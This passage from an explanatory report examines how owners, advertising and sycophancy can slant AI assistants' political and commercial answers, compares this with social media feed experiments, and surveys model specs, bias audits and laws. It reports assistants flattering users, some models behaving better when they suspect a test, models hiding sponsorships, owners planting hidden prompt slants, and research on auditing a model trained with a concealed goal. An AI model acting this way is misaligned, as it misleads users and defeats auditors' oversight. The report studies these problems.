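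Subscriptions are also only a partial safeguard, because they remove the owner's incentive to maximize time spent but not the incentive to win users' approval. A subscriber who talks to an assistant for three hours a day pays the same as one who talks for ten minutes, and costs more to serve, so the owner gains nothing from the extra time. But the owner still needs subscribers to renew, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a model that had taken their side.

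The risk of being sued gives the owners of AI assistants a reason to avoid false statements. Social networks mostly lack this reason because, in the United States, a law known as Section 230 generally prevents people from suing a platform over what its users post. Lawyers who spoke to The Daily Upside (2025) doubted that the law would protect an AI company from claims over what its chatbot writes. But flattery, like slanted advice, often contains no false statement to sue over.

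OpenAI's revenue currently supports the optimists' view. Advertising still brings in less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, while ChatGPT Go, the company's cheapest paid plan, cost $96 a year at January's price. If OpenAI met its 2030 advertising target with today's audience, it would earn nearly as much from showing ads to a typical free user as from a Go subscription.

An advertiser who pays by the click wants to reach people who are about to buy something, so a two-minute conversation about running shoes may be worth more to OpenAI than an hour of complaints about politicians. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) said that advertisements would not appear near conversations about politics. Under that rule, flattering users' political views earns OpenAI nothing directly, though it could still bring them back to the app.

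So far, the amount of flattery from an assistant does not depend closely on its owner's business model. Anthropic's models are sycophantic too, although the company carries no advertisements and earns most of its money from businesses and developers. Advertising has not visibly increased flattery either, but ChatGPT has carried advertisements only since February 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested most models through developer interfaces, so they could have missed a change that an owner made only to its app.

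### The pledge on time spent

In the same January statement, OpenAI promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." No large social network built its advertising business on such a promise. Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, wrote the statement. She had earlier led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed, according to Digiday.

The promise does not cover other measures of engagement. The Decoder, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that in October 2025, three months before Simo's statement, OpenAI was aiming to increase ChatGPT's daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Khaleej Times' reprint of that investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI also pays attention to "whether users return". In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI says that usage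 patterns are among the things it compares when it tests a new model on users.

A company could pursue all of these goals without optimising for time spent. Someone who opens ChatGPT six times a day for two minutes counts as an active user and sees advertisements, but spends less time there than someone who has one long conversation a day. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people more likely to say they would return. But people also return to a tool because it works, so a target for daily users doesn't prove that OpenAI rewards flattery.

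In December 2025, as Gemini gained users, Altman delayed work on advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges*. The delay suggests that competition can take priority over advertising. Speed and reliability help all users, but personalisation could help or harm them, since OpenAI has found that a model's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

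There is no public evidence that OpenAI has broken the pledge, but outsiders have no good way to check. For them to do so, the company would have to publish which measures decide whether a new model launches, and what it does when a version that users return to more often scores worse on sycophancy. OpenAI faced roughly that choice with the GPT-4o update, and it initially chose the version users liked.

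### When flattery and the owner's slant conflict

Flattery moves an answer towards the user's view, while an owner's slant moves it towards the owner's. Suppose the evidence on a tax proposal supports a rating of 50 out of 100, the owner would like people to rate it at 30, and the assistant moves a fifth of the way towards each person it is trying to please:

answer = 50 + 0.2 × (user's view − 50) + 0.2 × (owner's view − 50)

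A user who starts at 70 gets 50 + 4 − 4 = 50, which looks balanced because the flattery and the owner's slant offset each other. An auditor who posed only as this user would find nothing wrong. A user who starts at 30 gets 50 − 4 − 4 = 42, because both biases lower the answer. If the public is evenly divided between these two kinds of user, the flattery cancels out but the owner's slant remains, and the average answer is 46.

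The conflict also restrains owners, because training on users' approval would tend to remove a slant that users notice and dislike. Users gave lower ratings to the assistant that covertly argued against basic income, for example. An owner who keeps the slant has to accept lower ratings from users who disagree with it.

Flattering users' existing views can restrain an owner's slant, but this restraint is weakest where users have no opinion to flatter, as with an unfamiliar ballot measure or a choice between two dishwashers. An owner might also hope that flattery would make people more receptive on other subjects. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a similar effect and found no sign that praise made unwelcome information easier to accept. However, the conversations they studied lasted only a few minutes, and someone who has confided in an assistant for a year may trust it much more.

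## Effects on political belief compared with social media

A social media feed shows people many others' views in public, while an assistant usually answers in private. Someone who opens X during an argument about the federal budget might see a senator's statement, a nurse's complaint and a joke, each with an author's name and public replies. If the same person asks ChatGPT about the budget, they get a few paragraphs in a single voice, which nobody else can see or dispute.

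A social media platform such as X can promote or bury posts that other people write, and its feed can show users subjects they never asked about. An AI assistant's owner can influence the facts, emphasis and tone of every answer, but the assistant usually answers only when someone asks a question. Grok gives its owner some of both powers because it also replies to posts on X, although those replies are public and other users can object to them.

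A social media feed carries a wider range of opinion than an AI assistant does, including conspiracy theories and unpopular views that later turn out to be right. An assistant combines many sources into one account and tends to give the most space to the accepted view.

Outsiders struggle to examine both social media feeds and AI assistants. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that a personalised system responds to a user's history, which its earlier output has influenced, so testers can't cover all the possible histories. For social media, researchers can pay volunteers to install a browser extension that records their feed. Volunteers may be less willing to share their conversations with an assistant, since people also use assistants to discuss their relationships, health and money, as Election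 Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* points out. Researchers can instead question assistants themselves, as a team at MIT did when it collected 16 million answers about an election. One of its members told Fortune (2025) that someone should repeat the exercise at every US election. But this method records what assistants tell researchers, which may differ from what they tell voters.

### The 2020 experiments with Meta

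The largest experiments on feeds took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change what consenting users saw. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) studied more than 20,000 users each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political opinions and feelings about the other party did not change detectably.

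Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested the "echo chamber" theory in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They showed users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including users' opinions of candidates and belief in false claims.

Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Polarisation and turnout barely changed. People who deactivated Facebook reported slightly fewer net votes for Trump, but the difference did not reach the significance threshold the team had set in advance.

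Critics doubt that the experiments reflected how Facebook normally works. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, so the standard algorithm used for comparison was spreading less of it than usual. Michael Wagner, the project's invited observer, considered the research sound but described its independence as "by permission", because Meta knew its own systems far better than the academics did.

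Most participants had used an algorithmic feed for years, so removing it for three months can't show how it had already affected their opinions.

### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in both directions, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The table shows how many percentage points each switch added, compared with people who kept their original feed.

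| Opinion or behaviour | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with or how they felt about the other one.

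Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the algorithm introducing people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. Among people who had switched to the algorithmic feed, even the chronological feed came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who later turns the algorithm off keeps seeing those accounts. If the same thing happened on Facebook, it would help explain why switching to the chronological feed had so little effect in 2020.

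The explanation is plausible, but people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much control they want over what they read. There were also only about 1,200 of them, so the estimates in the first column are much less precise than those in the second.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in Science in 2025 under a different title, describes an experiment with a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on X as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four of them. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved flagged posts down some people's feeds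 and added more of them to others'.

The 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 points. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings towards the other party normally take about three years to change that much. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the increase could be close to zero. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

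Gauthier and colleagues found no change in hostility between parties, probably because they replaced one whole feed with another. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of the hostile posts from the first group's view and left the rest of the feed mostly alone.

About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the changes had no detectable effect on how much they used it. An owner could make similar changes to calm people down or make them angrier without losing many users.

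### Did Musk's ownership change what X promotes?

Twitter's algorithm favoured the right before Musk bought the company in October 2022. Twitter had kept a random group of nearly two million accounts on a chronological feed, which could be compared directly with the algorithmic one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) reports that around the 2022 midterms, just before the biggest changes at the company, the algorithm's influence on partisan slant was small compared with differences in which accounts people followed.

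The clearest sign of Musk's influence is the reach of his own posts. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, analysed feeds that other researchers had collected from US users in February 2023. Among 376 people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, Musk's posts appeared in 94 people's chronological feeds and 179 people's algorithmic feeds. Posts from the US president's official account appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 algorithmic ones. That month, the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had changed the system to boost Musk's posts after one of them got fewer views than a post by President Biden.

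Right-leaning accounts in general also gained from the algorithm, but the gain disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. They conclude that the algorithm probably did not boost accounts because of their politics.

That doesn't rule out the owner's influence. If Musk mostly replied to conservatives and the algorithm promoted whomever he replied to, conservatives would gain because he owns X. An analysis that adjusted for his replies would still show no advantage for the right.

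Later studies found a similar lean. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found it using automated accounts during the 2024 presidential campaign. Efstratiou and colleagues report that X's recommendations to non-followers benefited right-leaning accounts most. In the weeks after the election, Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts, each controlled by a language model playing an invented person. X's algorithm promoted right-leaning posts to both left- and right-leaning accounts, and showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts than the chronological feed did. Because these accounts were new and had no real users, X may have treated them differently from established ones.

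Engagement could produce much of this pattern without any instruction from Musk. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, describes research on 715 X users in autumn 2024. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions but seemed to have a large influence on their feeds. Democrats often replied to posts that conflicted with their values and then received more posts like them. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said it was unclear why this affected Democrats more, and that X might contain more right-wing posts.

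*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), by contrast, found that news links in X's algorithmic feed came from less extreme sources than those in the chronological feed. But it also found far less news in the algorithmic feed (0.94% of posts, compared with 3.26%). Gauthier and colleagues similarly found that the algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. A study that counts only news links can therefore find a feed moderate even when activists supply most of its slant.

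None of these studies used the same method before and after Musk's purchase of Twitter. There is good evidence that he increased his own reach, but not enough to determine how much further right he moved the rest of the feed.

Reach does not guarantee results either. Musk gave more than $445 million to Republican causes before the 2026 midterms and posted steadily in their favour. Cameron (2026) reports in *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence* that this brought him no visible electoral gain, and that the candidates he backed for senator and governor in Texas both lost. They might have lost by more without him, but the result is consistent with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that the feed changed opinions on current issues without changing party loyalty.

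### The Financial Times test

In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued that AI assistants may have the opposite effect to social media. He tested them on 61 policy questions and concluded that they draw people away from political extremes. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, he found, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. His data on public opinion came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

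Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate the users. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, describes the method in a critique for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch gave half of the simulated users opinions based on the survey and had them all discuss politics with the assistants. He then estimated where each user would end up:

new opinion = 0.8 × original opinion + 0.2 × assistant's opinion

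Suppose two users start at 20 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the assistant is at 50. The formula moves each user 20% of the way towards the assistant, to 26 and 74, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. Any assistant that gives both users the same answer will narrow the gap by 20%, wherever it is on the scale. The test can therefore provide evidence about where assistants stand, but it assumes that people move towards them.

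Rosen-Birch says the 20% figure has no justification. Burn-Murdoch cited a large persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the models in it were instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. Rosen-Birch also objects that a language model may not respond to an argument as a person would, and that assistants flatter users. Flattery weakens the effect in the formula. If the assistant moves halfway towards users at 20 and 80, it gives answers at 35 and 65. The users then move to 23 and 77, which narrows the gap between them by 10% instead of 20%. If the assistant fully adopts each user's opinion, the gap doesn't narrow.

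One experiment with people gives Burn-Murdoch some support. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap between participants by about a fifth, almost exactly what Burn-Murdoch had assumed. But participants had less reason to defend a position on the study's topic, a tax bill, than they would on abortion or immigration.

The 20% effect also can't apply to every conversation. If it did, only about 11% of a person's original opinion would remain after ten conversations, and regular users would already think much like their assistants.

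### How moderate are the assistants?

Tests give different results for the assistants' political leanings. One classifies Grok as centre-right, but in a Washington Post test reported by The Decoder, Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in answer to 40% of political questions. The rate was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 7% of the time and otherwise gave both sides.

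Both could be right, because a model can lean left on some subjects and right on others, as Grok did in the New York Times' test of its system prompts. The averages also depend on which questions researchers choose and on whether they measure a model's position or how readily it describes the opposing one.

The assistants' positions relative to each other are more consistent. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that when more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from eight companies' models, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. In Forum AI's test before the midterms, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

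What counts as extreme is also open to dispute. In From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a blogger who discussed the data with Burn-Murdoch online argues that the survey questions exaggerate differences between the parties' voters, and that the far-left position on them is roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the users whom assistants drew away from the extremes held ordinary Democratic opinions.

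### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that assistants could undo some harm from social media. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction showed no sign of fading after two months.

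That effect is unusually durable. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between models and expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect had vanished after ten months. One possible reason for the difference is that a conspiracy theory often rests on a few specific claims, such as how steel behaves in a fire. Someone who learns why a claim is wrong may not go back to it, whereas a general argument about taxes is easier to forget.

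A related experiment had 1,035 US adults talk to a chatbot that disagreed with them about a divisive political subject, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine, according to a summary from the Social Science Research Council. The researchers programmed some versions to argue back firmly and others to argue back while accepting other views and asking questions. They concluded that brief conversations with a model can make people's opinions less extreme.

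In both experiments, researchers instructed the model to challenge the participant. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and tends to agree with its user. A committed believer may also never ask an assistant to test the conspiracy theory. The later study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a model free to lie can strengthen belief in a conspiracy as well as weaken it. The benefit therefore depends on what the owner tells the model to do.

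### Whose centre?

The philosopher Dan Williams gives the hopeful interpretation. In a passage quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), he calls social media a "democratising technology" that moved power from experts to the public, and language models a "technocratising force" that moves it back. According to Hvylya, he compares assistants to the journalist Walter Lippmann's proposal for official "intelligence bureaus" that would gather facts and explain them to citizens. Williams thinks an assistant can do this more tactfully than a human expert, because people don't feel looked down on.

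From Arse to Elbow objects that social media and AI assistants both belong to a few rich owners, and that centrists are attracted to AI because it offers control over which opinions count as reasonable. The blogger also doubts that social media caused the polarisation assistants are meant to reduce, since it began rising in the United States in the 1970s. Some fringe opinions will turn out to be correct, and a model that repeats conventional wisdom will marginalise them along with the false ones.

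Much of this disagreement comes from treating expert opinion and moderate opinion as the same thing. Experts agree that vaccines don't cause autism, so an answer halfway between them and their critics would be wrong. The blogger makes the same point about climate change, on which news organisations misled people by giving both sides equal space. But expertise can't settle whether abortion should be legal, and an assistant that draws everyone towards one answer is spreading somebody's values. Williams's case is much stronger for questions that experts can settle than for questions that depend on values.

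The blogger also takes the assistants' positions as evidence that they reflect their owners' preferences. That explanation fits Grok better than DeepSeek, because a Chinese company has no obvious reason to promote the views of the American centre-left. DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini more likely lean the same way because they were trained on similar text.

The larger concern is that an owner could move the centre. If the owner shifts the assistant from 50 to 60, the two users who started at 20 and 80 end up at 28 and 76. The gap between them is still 48 points, but their average has risen from 50 to 52. A researcher who measured only polarisation would report the same improvement in both cases and miss the shift.

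The 2025 changes to Grok's system prompt show that such a move is technically easy, but Brookings found no clear sign of it in the other main assistants.

Competing assistants could weaken such a shift, but they could also undermine the benefit Williams hopes for. If conservatives choose Grok and liberals choose ChatGPT, each group could converge on its own assistant's position, and the two groups might move further apart.

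### Which effects can be compared

The closest comparison is between Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X's algorithm and Velez and colleagues' experiment on an assistant that covertly argued against basic income. Both ran for about two months with people using a realistic product. X's algorithm moved opinion by 0.12 standard deviations and the covert assistant by 0.034. The feed's effect was between three and four times as large, though the margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be much smaller.

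Even this comparison has problems. X's algorithm influenced people across many subjects, and nobody has shown that it was designed to persuade them of anything. The assistant was meant to influence opinion on a single subject, which seldom came up. Velez and colleagues also compared two versions of an assistant. The equivalent of switching on X's algorithm would be giving an ordinary assistant to people who had never used one, and the experiment can't show how that would affect their opinions.

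A single open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, three times as much as seven weeks of using X's algorithmic feed did. But the participants had agreed to discuss the subject and answered the survey immediately afterward.

Some results can't be compared. Piccardi and colleagues found a shift of about two degrees in how warmly people feel towards their opponents, while Hackenburg and colleagues' large experiment found an average shift of nine points in agreement with a policy. Both scales run from 0 to 100, but a point means something different on each.

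Social media and AI assistants differ even more in political exposure than in effect size. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw an average of 158 posts a day. About a third, or roughly 50 a day, were on politics or social issues. Heavy users raise that average, and the researchers had selected people with some politics in their feeds. Anthropic reported that 0.5% of Claude conversations were about elections. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. That figure leaves out other political subjects, but a broader count would have to be vastly higher to match the exposure on social media.

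Campaigns that want to persuade voters through conversation have the same difficulty. Hedrih (2026) describes two experiments in which chatbots and traditional methods were equally persuasive. Persuading a voter by chatbot cost an estimated $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but traditional methods still worked better at scale.

A feed's effects may also last longer than an assistant's. People in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment kept following the activists the algorithm had shown them, so they kept receiving new posts. A conversation with an assistant doesn't usually lead to a similar stream of new content. That could change as assistants start sending daily news summaries, as the one in Velez and colleagues' experiment did, because the owner would then choose the subjects as well as write the answers.

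## Rules, audits and other safeguards

Most of the rules that restrain AI assistants come from the assistants' owners. Outside researchers test whether models follow some of these rules. A few laws also apply, though legislators wrote most of them with shops, search engines and social networks in mind.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) has a rule called "No other objectives", which bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal. Neither users nor businesses can override this. In one example, someone short of money who mostly wants coding hints and help with emails asks whether to upgrade from the free plan. The approved answer compares the plans and suggests that the free one may be enough.

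The rule covers goals the model might adopt by itself, so it doesn't stop a business from telling the model what to sell. In another example, a shop called Acme tells the model not to mention other stores and to steer customers towards Acme's products, and the approved answer follows both instructions. OpenAI's rules therefore allow much of Wu and colleagues' system prompt for their flight-booking site.

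OpenAI's models should be objective by default on contested subjects, but a business or a user can ask for a particular viewpoint. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a stricter standard for ChatGPT, a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise its objectivity. That would rule out what xAI did to Grok in 2025. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. This would cover training as well, but outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to check.

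Another rule makes hidden instructions harder to find. The model must keep the text of its instructions private by default and refuse to confirm or deny that a confidential one exists. It should not quietly apply an instruction in a way that would mislead the user, unless the instruction is marked confidential. OpenAI has a reason for secrecy, since some of its policies describe dangerous information, but a business could use the same exception to hide a sponsor.

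OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should still approach questions objectively and should not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. The second requirement is aimed at political flattery. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that the "red-line principles", including the promise about system messages, had not changed. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

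OpenAI can change any of these promises at any time. It revised the document in August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Claude's constitution relies more on character and judgment than on rules. It tells Claude not to favour Anthropic when helping users, and it lets businesses restrict what Claude does but not turn Claude against users' basic interests. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 usually resisted recommending the expensive sponsored flight but rarely disclosed a sponsorship.

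*SpecEval* (2025) concludes that significant gaps remain between what developers promise and how their models behave. OpenAI says gaps occur in its own models because training can lag behind its published rules or accidentally teach the opposite, and can't cover every situation. It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. Published rules are still useful to outsiders, because a company that has promised objectivity can't easily defend a slant as a design choice.

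### Published prompts and the companies' own tests

Changing the system prompt is the fastest and cheapest way to slant an assistant, and publishing the prompt lets outsiders see such changes. xAI and Anthropic publish prompts for their assistants. The best evidence that publishing prompts helps comes from X's "Explain this post" feature, where researchers traced a slant on abortion to a single published guideline.

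But a published prompt may be incomplete, as it was when some requests to Grok included hidden instructions, and it can't reveal a bias that came from training. A company can also withhold the most important version of a prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025) note in *Don't Change My View* that the altered prompt behind Grok's posts about "white genocide" never became public.

OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models for political bias. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing political sides. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. It rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic released the prompts so that others could repeat the test.

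Grok's high score suggests a limit of this method. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when someone asks a neutral question. Companies also usually test models through the developer interface, and the New York Times found that Grok was much more neutral there than with xAI's instructions.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used the company's own definition of political bias and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of it. That is a share of all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 200 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones.

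### Comparing matched prompts

Outsiders can look for bias without the owner's cooperation by sending an assistant two versions of a question that differ in one detail, such as the name of the company offering the user a job. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail. This method can find a bias whether it came from training, a system prompt or a filter. It produced most of the evidence that some models favour their makers.

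Auditors need many answers to detect a small bias. Suppose an assistant recommends a phone in 50% of answers when a rival makes it and in 53% when the assistant's owner does. An auditor would need about 4,400 answers to each version of the question to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Technical details can also distort the results. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments, the first attempt found sponsored recommendations in only 4.7% of answers. The model grading the answers had run out of space before giving a verdict, so the software recorded every answer as unclear. With that fixed, the rate for the same ten models ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on which of three models did the grading. An auditor can be more confident in a difference between two versions graded the same way than in either rate alone.

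Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested, as Claude sometimes did in Finke and Casper's study. Auditors can make their questions look ordinary or use real conversations that people have donated, but neither method would reliably find a loyalty that appears only in the last week of a campaign.

Auditors can find an AI model's hidden aims more easily when they have more access to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Most outside auditors of commercial assistants can also only question the model.

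### Monitoring for sudden changes

Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test to detect when an owner has changed an assistant's answers. An auditor asks the same set of questions several times, stores the answers and repeats this later. Software turns each answer into an embedding, averages the embeddings from each round and calculates how similar the two averages are.

Two batches always differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the software repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the batches and recalculates the similarity. Then

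p = share of shuffles with a similarity of s or lower

Shuffling mixes old and new answers together, which makes the batches more alike if the answers have shifted, and p falls close to zero. If the owner has changed nothing, shuffling should make little difference, and p will usually be well above zero. Kröger and Barkett report a change when p is below 0.05.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by adding religious or political instructions to some system prompts. One set of prompts told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it, and the questions were about politics in general. The method gave the right verdict in 95% to 100% of comparisons. It was also right in all 50 comparisons using Grok 4's published prompt and a version rewritten to favour conservative Christianity.

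The method is best used as an alarm, because it can show that answers have changed but not in which direction or whether the change matters. Earlier work found that even a typing error in a system prompt could set it off. It would not detect a slant that had been present since the model's release. With a 5% false-alarm rate per topic, an auditor watching 20 topics would also get about one false alarm per round on average. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more small changes. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, so the method may work less well on slants introduced through training or search.

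The original version of the test was designed to detect whether a service used a particular system prompt. An auditor could use it to check whether an assistant runs on the prompt its owner has published, provided the same model is available through the developer interface.

### Laws on advertising, manipulation and self-preferencing

Qiu and Mei suggest a different response to each source of commercial influence: disclosure rules for paid advertising, competition law for owners that favour their own products, and better security against outsiders who manipulate assistants' answers. Existing law is divided in roughly the same way but has large gaps.

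| Law | What it restricts | Does it reach assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive commercial practices | Yes, but not ordinary political slant |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Yes, since February 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risks from very large platforms and search engines | Yes, inside a designated service |
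| EU Digital Markets Act | Designated "gatekeepers" that rank their own products above rivals' | Partly, through services such as Google Search |
| California's BASED Act, proposed in 2026 | Self-preferencing by the largest platforms | Depends on how it defines a platform |

Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long told search engines to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones, and hiding that a recommendation in an AI assistant's answer was paid for would probably violate the same principle. Section 5 also applies to voluntary promises. If OpenAI secretly let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, the FTC could treat the company's promise to keep answers independent as deceptive. But the agency would need evidence,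 and individuals can't sue under Section 5.

Political slant is much harder to regulate under American law. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A law requiring assistants to be politically balanced would face a similar challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts have not settled whether an assistant's answers count as its owner's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

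The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites another American law, California's SB-942, as a possible model because it requires companies to disclose AI-generated content. The law covers images, video and audio, but not text. Even if it covered text, people would learn only that a machine wrote an answer, not whether someone had slanted it.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously distort people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. The ban might cover an assistant that tricked people in financial trouble into taking ruinous loans, but it probably wouldn't cover one that moved opinion on a tax by two points, because the harm to any one person would be slight and the European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion.

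The Digital Services Act is better suited to bias that affects many people slightly. Once the Commission designates a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, its owner must assess risks to elections and public debate and take steps to reduce them. The owner must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission has designated Google Search and X, so the law covers Google's AI summaries and Grok's replies on X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X, mainly about sexualised images.

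A standalone assistant is a less certain case. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Designation would give auditors more access. It would also give officials a say in which political answers count as a risk, which could add to the government pressure described earlier.

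The Digital Markets Act bars a designated service from ranking its owner's products above similar ones from competitors. In March 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Google Search had broken this rule by favouring Google's own services, such as shopping and flight search. The law lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but the Commission designated none in its first round in 2023.

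In California, state senator Scott Wiener's BASED Act also targets self-preferencing. Such a ban suits a list of phones or flights, where an investigator can see what came first. It would miss most of the bias researchers have measured toward an assistant's own company, such as a gentler account of bad news or a more optimistic forecast.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes three further rules: regular independent audits of AI advertising, a ban on paid influence over answers, and a strict separation between the staff who optimise advertising and those who train the model to behave well. Separation would make it harder for advertising staff to ask the training staff for favours, but it would do less to stop a chief executive who oversees both groups from choosing the model that earns more.

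### A duty of loyalty

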